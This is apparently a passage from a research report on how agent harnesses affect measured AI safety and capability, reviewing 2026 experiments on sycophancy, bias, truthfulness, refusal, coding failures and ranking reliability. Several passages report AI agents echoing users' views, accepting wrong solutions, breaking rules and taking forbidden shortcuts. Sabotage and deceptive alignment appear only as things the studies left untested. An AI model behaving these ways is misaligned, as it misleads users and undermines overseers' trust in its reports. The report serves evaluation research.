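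Anthropic has promised to test every prompt change on each model, release risky changes gradually, and have more staff use the public version. LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) argues that developers also need information while a problem is happening rather than weeks later.

### Records that could identify the fault

A screenshot of a bad answer would have looked much the same under any of these faults. Different records would have told them apart:

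| Record | What it could have revealed |
|---|---|
| Effort setting sent with each request | The lower default |
| Instructions to the API about which reasoning to keep | The discarded reasoning |
| Full system prompt, with its version | The length limits |
| Server and type of chip | The 2025 faults |
| Model used for each sub-task | Work handed to Haiku |

Even a complete transcript on the user's computer might not have exposed the caching bug, because the API discarded the reasoning after receiving the request. The transcript would have included the whole conversation but not the instruction attached to the request.

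*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends keeping activity logs, system documentation with a history of changes, and information about tools. Developers often hold records that outsiders lack. Some are too sensitive to publish, so the paper suggests giving investigators access on request. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) adds the useful practice of labeling each record by whether the benchmark, the scaffold or the model produced it. The public has almost none of these records for the deleted inbox or Gupta's lost files.

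The model name alone does not identify the system a person used. Between February and April 20, a person using Opus 4.6 in Claude Code with default settings could have encountered at least five systems: high effort, medium effort, either of these with discarded reasoning, and high effort with length limits. Outside trackers such as AI Stupid Level (2026) test models daily to detect changes behind an unchanged API name. A tracker that called the API directly would have found nothing wrong in April. To detect all three changes, it would have had to run Claude Code with default settings, record the version, and leave some sessions idle for more than an hour before resuming them.

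## One model in several harnesses: how much measured safety changes

Anthropic could separate the effect of a prompt change from that of a new model because it controlled both. Few of the other cases allow this. Andon Labs, for example, replaced its shop's model and harness together, and Chen's swap of summarizer and agent varied only one part of the harness. Running the same models in several harnesses on the same tasks is a more general approach. Several researchers did this in 2026, but they mostly measured how models answer test questions or how many tasks they finish, rather than whether agents break rules or deceive people.

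### Six models, four configurations

One experiment collected 62,808 answers from six models: GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Mistral Large 2 and Llama 4 Maverick. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) calls it one of the largest of its kind. The researcher who ran the experiment discarded 2,696 answers, mostly because an older Gemini model had answered by mistake, and analyzed the remaining 60,112.

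The questions came from four tests, each with its own definition of "safe". In TruthfulQA, the safe answer is the true one rather than a common misconception. In BBQ, it is the one that doesn't rely on a social stereotype. In a sycophancy test, it is the one that doesn't echo the user's opinion. In the fourth test, built from XSTest and OR-Bench, the safe behavior is to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones that sound harmful.

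| Configuration | How the model answers | Safe answers |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | In a single call | 75.9% |
| ReAct | In a loop, with a calculator, a text search and a scratchpad | 75.1% |
| Critic | A second copy of the model reviews the answer, and the first may revise it once | 75.0% |
| Map-reduce | The model splits the question into parts, answers each separately and combines the results | 68.6% |

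The researcher had decided in advance to treat differences of less than two percentage points as negligible, and the differences for ReAct and the critic were both that small. Map-reduce produced about one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

The small effect of ReAct is weak evidence about agents that run for days. The model called a tool in only about a quarter of the ReAct runs with usable records. In the rest, it answered without using tools. No run involved compaction or a memory file.

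The average for map-reduce also hides large differences between tests. The share of safe answers fell from 83.5% to 64.2% on TruthfulQA and by about 8 points on BBQ, but rose on the refusal test. That rise was not clearly an improvement, because while GPT-5.2 wrongly refused fewer harmless requests (37%, down from 57%), Llama 4 refused fewer harmful ones (83%, down from 94%).

### Robert, Margaret or "Not answerable"

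Part of the map-reduce effect came from a change in the question. One BBQ question offers the answers "Robert", "Not answerable" and "Margaret". If the accompanying passage doesn't contain the answer, a model that gets the question directly can choose "Not answerable".

Under map-reduce, the model first divides the question into parts. In one recorded case, the two parts were to find the relevant information in the passage and then to answer the question. The calls that work on these parts don't receive the answer options, so one of them may name Robert. The final call receives the options again, along with "Robert" as a finding from an earlier step. If the model then chooses Robert, the test counts the answer as biased. DeepSeek's rate of biased answers to such ambiguous questions rose from 2.7% to 28.9% under map-reduce.

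The researcher traced what each call received and found the options in 75 of 150 original questions but in only 8 of 423 inputs to the calls that worked on the parts. Sub-agents can miss a rule in an OpenClaw agent's MEMORY.md in much the same way, because they don't receive that file.

A bug in a side experiment had a more extreme effect. The code for testing three commercial agent frameworks left out the answer options, and no model ever chose "unknown". This looked like a dramatic increase in bias until the researcher read the prompts and found the omission. In another test, the scoring code read the pronoun "I" as an answer letter, which caused most of a 48-point gap between two frameworks.

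### How much of the loss came from the missing options

To measure the effect of the missing options, the researcher restored them to every call and told the model to consider them. Five models answered the same 200 questions from TruthfulQA and BBQ:

| Model | Safe, direct | Safe, map-reduce | Safe, map-reduce with options | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
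| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

Across the five models, map-reduce reduced the number of safe answers by 173, and restoring the options recovered 103 of those, or about 60%. This is only a rough estimate of the effect of the missing options, because the instruction to consider them also changed the prompt. The estimate does not cover the other two tests.

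A separate experiment used 220 questions and gave every call the full question. With multiple-choice questions, direct answers and this version of map-reduce each produced 772 safe or correct answers out of 1,100. With open-ended questions, direct answers produced 843 and map-reduce produced 837. These results fit Starace's summary that the harness has little effect when the question format stays the same. But they don't show that splitting a question is harmless, because this version never split one. In the test with restored options, about 40% of the loss remained.

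The question format had a larger effect than ReAct or the critic. In the same experiment, models resisted the user's opinion in 33.7% of multiple-choice answers and 53.3% of open-ended ones. GPT-5.2 was the least sycophantic model on multiple-choice questions, and Opus was the least sycophantic on open-ended ones. A program scored the multiple-choice answers and another model judged the open-ended ones, so some of the gap may come from the scoring. Someone who compared a multiple-choice test of a bare model with an open-ended test of an agent could mistake this gap for an effect of the harness.

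### The critic's instructions

The critic had almost no effect on the overall average, but it lowered accuracy from 84.9% to 67.9% on BBQ questions whose passages contained the answer. It was told to look for bias, among other faults, which may have made models less likely to name a person even when the passage gave the answer.

A follow-up kept the number of calls at four and changed only how strongly the prompts warned about bias. With the mildest wording, no model's BBQ accuracy changed by more than 4 points. With the strongest wording, accuracy fell for all six models, by 2.3 points for Opus and 22 for Mistral. But strong warnings about common misconceptions raised every model's TruthfulQA score. The extra calls alone therefore made little difference, and the effect of strong wording depended on the test.

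### Opposite effects on sycophancy

Map-reduce barely changed average sycophancy, but only because large changes in individual models canceled out:

| Model | Resisted the user's opinion, direct | Resisted, map-reduce | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 |
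| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 |

One possible reason is that Opus repeated users' personal details more often than Llama when it split the question. The users in these questions describe themselves, often including their politics, before asking for an opinion. Opus repeated the user's political leaning, values or opinions in about half of its sub-questions, and Llama in about a quarter. Opus resisted the user's view 19% of the time when it repeated these details and 46% of the time when it left them out. This doesn't prove that repeating them caused the difference, because the questions that led Opus to do so may have invited agreement anyway. Deleting the details from the sub-questions and rerunning the final step would be a better test.

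Careless answering could explain Llama's gain, since even random choices would avoid the user's view at least half the time, but it can't explain why Opus got worse. Unreadable answers may account for part of Opus's drop, because the researcher counted them as unsafe. Across all of Opus's multiple-choice tests, leaving them out reduces the loss under map-reduce from 14.7 points to 10.7.

The experiment didn't cover scheming, power-seeking or deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims. It also didn't test whether models help with weapons of mass destruction or offensive hacking, partly because such tests could reveal new methods of attack. The small average effect on bias and truthfulness questions is therefore not evidence that the harness has little effect on sabotage.

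### A prompt that changed one model and not another

In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) argue that tests of a model can't establish how a product built on it will behave. Their experiment was much smaller and varied only the system prompt. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout answered medical, legal and technical questions under four prompts, producing 180 transcripts. Two raters who didn't know which prompt the model had received scored each transcript from 0 to 2 on several qualities. One was verification support, or how well an answer helps the user check it, for example by stating its assumptions.

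A prompt asking for such help raised Claude's average from 0.42 to 2.00, the maximum. GPT-4o scored 0.33 with and without the prompt. Llama's average fell from 1.25 to 0.50, though the differences in its scores across the four prompts could be due to chance.

Each of these averages comes from only 12 answers to incomplete questions. GPT-4o is much older than Opus 4.7, so the contrast may partly reflect progress in following instructions. GPT-4o's result is also odd because the model could evidently do what the verification prompt asked. Vishwarupe and colleagues illustrate the prompts with a separate conversation in which GPT-4o, given that prompt, states its confidence and assumptions and explains how to check its advice. They rate that answer 2. A repeat of the experiment should therefore include a check that the prompt reached GPT-4o every time.

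### Why the blame has no fixed shares

If the averages are right, they show an interaction: the effect of changing the harness depends on the model.

| Verification support (0 to 2) | Plain prompt | Verification prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.42 | 2.00 |

Suppose a company moves from GPT-4o with the plain prompt to Claude with the verification prompt, and its score rises by 1.67. If it changes the prompt first, the prompt adds nothing and the new model adds 1.67. If it changes the model first, the model adds 0.09 and the prompt 1.58. Both calculations are correct, so the data contain no single figure for the prompt's share. The size of the interaction is the difference between the prompt's two effects:

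$$I = (2.00 - 0.42) - (0.33 - 0.33) = 1.58$$

Averaging over the two orders would assign 0.79 to the prompt and 0.88 to the model, but that split is a convention. If the prompt and the model didn't interact, each would have the same share in either order.

The table still shows which changes a particular system needs. With the plain prompt, Claude needs only a better prompt, while GPT-4o needs both changes because either one alone has almost no effect.

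Whether a harness raises or lowers measured safety can depend on the model. In the sycophancy test, map-reduce made Opus more sycophantic and Llama less so. Opus resisted the user 38 points more often than Llama when both answered directly, but only 2.4 points more often under map-reduce.

In the large experiment, the choice of harness explained only 0.5% of the variation in safe answers, compared with 15.1% for the choice of test, which mostly reflects that some tests are harder than others. The harness figure describes an average effect, so it can hide large interactions because opposite changes cancel. For example, DeepSeek's score on TruthfulQA varied by 47.5 points across the four configurations.

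### Coding failures that followed the harness

The remaining studies measure capability, meaning whether agents complete their tasks. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three coding harnesses on the same 50 tasks, for 300 trials in all. Changing the harness moved a model's success rate by at most 8 points, and most of these differences could be chance. The ways in which the agents failed differed more clearly:

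| Harness | Model | Reasoning failure | Accepted a wrong solution | Ran out of time | Ran out of turns | Hang or error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | Qwen 3.6 Plus | 20 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Goose | MiniMax M2.5 | 15 | 0 | 7 | 8 | 3 |
| OpenCode | Qwen 3.6 Plus | 15 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| OpenCode | MiniMax M2.5 | 16 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| OpenHands | Qwen 3.6 Plus | 3 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| OpenHands | MiniMax M2.5 | 1 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 8 |

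Both models accepted wrong solutions in OpenHands but never in the other two harnesses. This is the best evidence for Vats and Golev's conclusion that each harness has its own pattern of failure. Their contrast between Goose and OpenCode is weaker, because reasoning failures were the most common kind in both. The researchers couldn't set a turn limit for OpenCode, so its agents never ran out of turns. The model mattered too, since MiniMax reached Goose's turn limit eight times and Qwen only once.

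Accepting a wrong solution resembles falsely reporting success, but the researchers classified how runs ended, not what agents told their users. OpenHands also has explicit verification steps, which may make this kind of failure easier to recognize in its runs. Having people read the final messages from all three harnesses would show whether OpenHands agents made more false claims.

### Do rankings survive a change of harness?

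Interactions can also reorder models. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, estimated how far different harnesses agree on which models are best, using almost 30,000 runs from nine benchmarks. Their measure is

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_M^2 + \sigma_{MT}^2/n}{\sigma_M^2 + \sigma_{MT}^2/n + \sigma_{MH}^2 + \sigma_e^2/n}$$

Here $\sigma_M^2$ is the variation from lasting differences between models, $\sigma_{MT}^2$ is the variation from models suiting particular tasks, $\sigma_{MH}^2$ is the variation from models suiting particular harnesses, $\sigma_e^2$ is the remaining variation, and $n$ is the number of tasks. As $n$ grows, the measure approaches $\sigma_M^2/(\sigma_M^2 + \sigma_{MH}^2)$. A value of 1 would mean every harness ranks the models alike.

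The estimates range from 0.15 on Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce scientific results. By the simplified formula, the match between model and harness contributes about 5.6 times as much variation as lasting differences between models on Online-Mind2Web, and about a sixth as much on CORE-Bench Hard. The estimates are uncertain because each benchmark had only two or three harnesses. Plausible values range from nearly 0 to 0.58 for Online-Mind2Web and from 0.63 to 0.95 for CORE-Bench Hard.

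Even an unlimited number of new tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most about 0.10, because each task repeats the same few pairings of model and harness. Rankings of complete systems (a model in a particular harness) were already very reliable, at 0.94 or higher. A buyer choosing between finished products can therefore rely on a benchmark even if it provides little information about the models alone.

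Better models don't necessarily depend less on their harness. Starace predicted that they would, and tested five models in three harnesses on GAIA, a set of research and file-reading tasks. On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy differed by 28 points between its best and worst harness, a larger gap than for the two smaller Claude models. This excludes runs affected by a software fault, and the gap falls to 14 points if those runs are counted as failures. The simplest harness also had a different web tool from the other two, which may explain part of the gap.

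### The missing test of misconduct

None of these studies ran agents in several complete harnesses while giving them an opportunity to deceive an operator, sabotage a job or break a rule. The nearest evidence comes from experiments that changed one component. GLM-5.1 broke far more rules with LangMem's summarizer than in Chen's own harness, and two Gemini models in *Instrumental Choices* took fewer forbidden shortcuts when they had an approved way to report being stuck. Neither result shows whether the same change would help or harm other models.

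A direct test would need many runs, because serious misconduct is usually rare. Suppose two models are each tested in two harnesses, and three of the four pairings break a rule in 5% of runs while the fourth breaks it in 10%. Reliably detecting that interaction would take about 730 runs of each pairing, or about 2,900 in total.

The experimenter would also have to record whether the rule reached every call in each harness. Otherwise an agent that never received the rule could look like one that ignored it, much as a missing "Not answerable" looked like prejudice.
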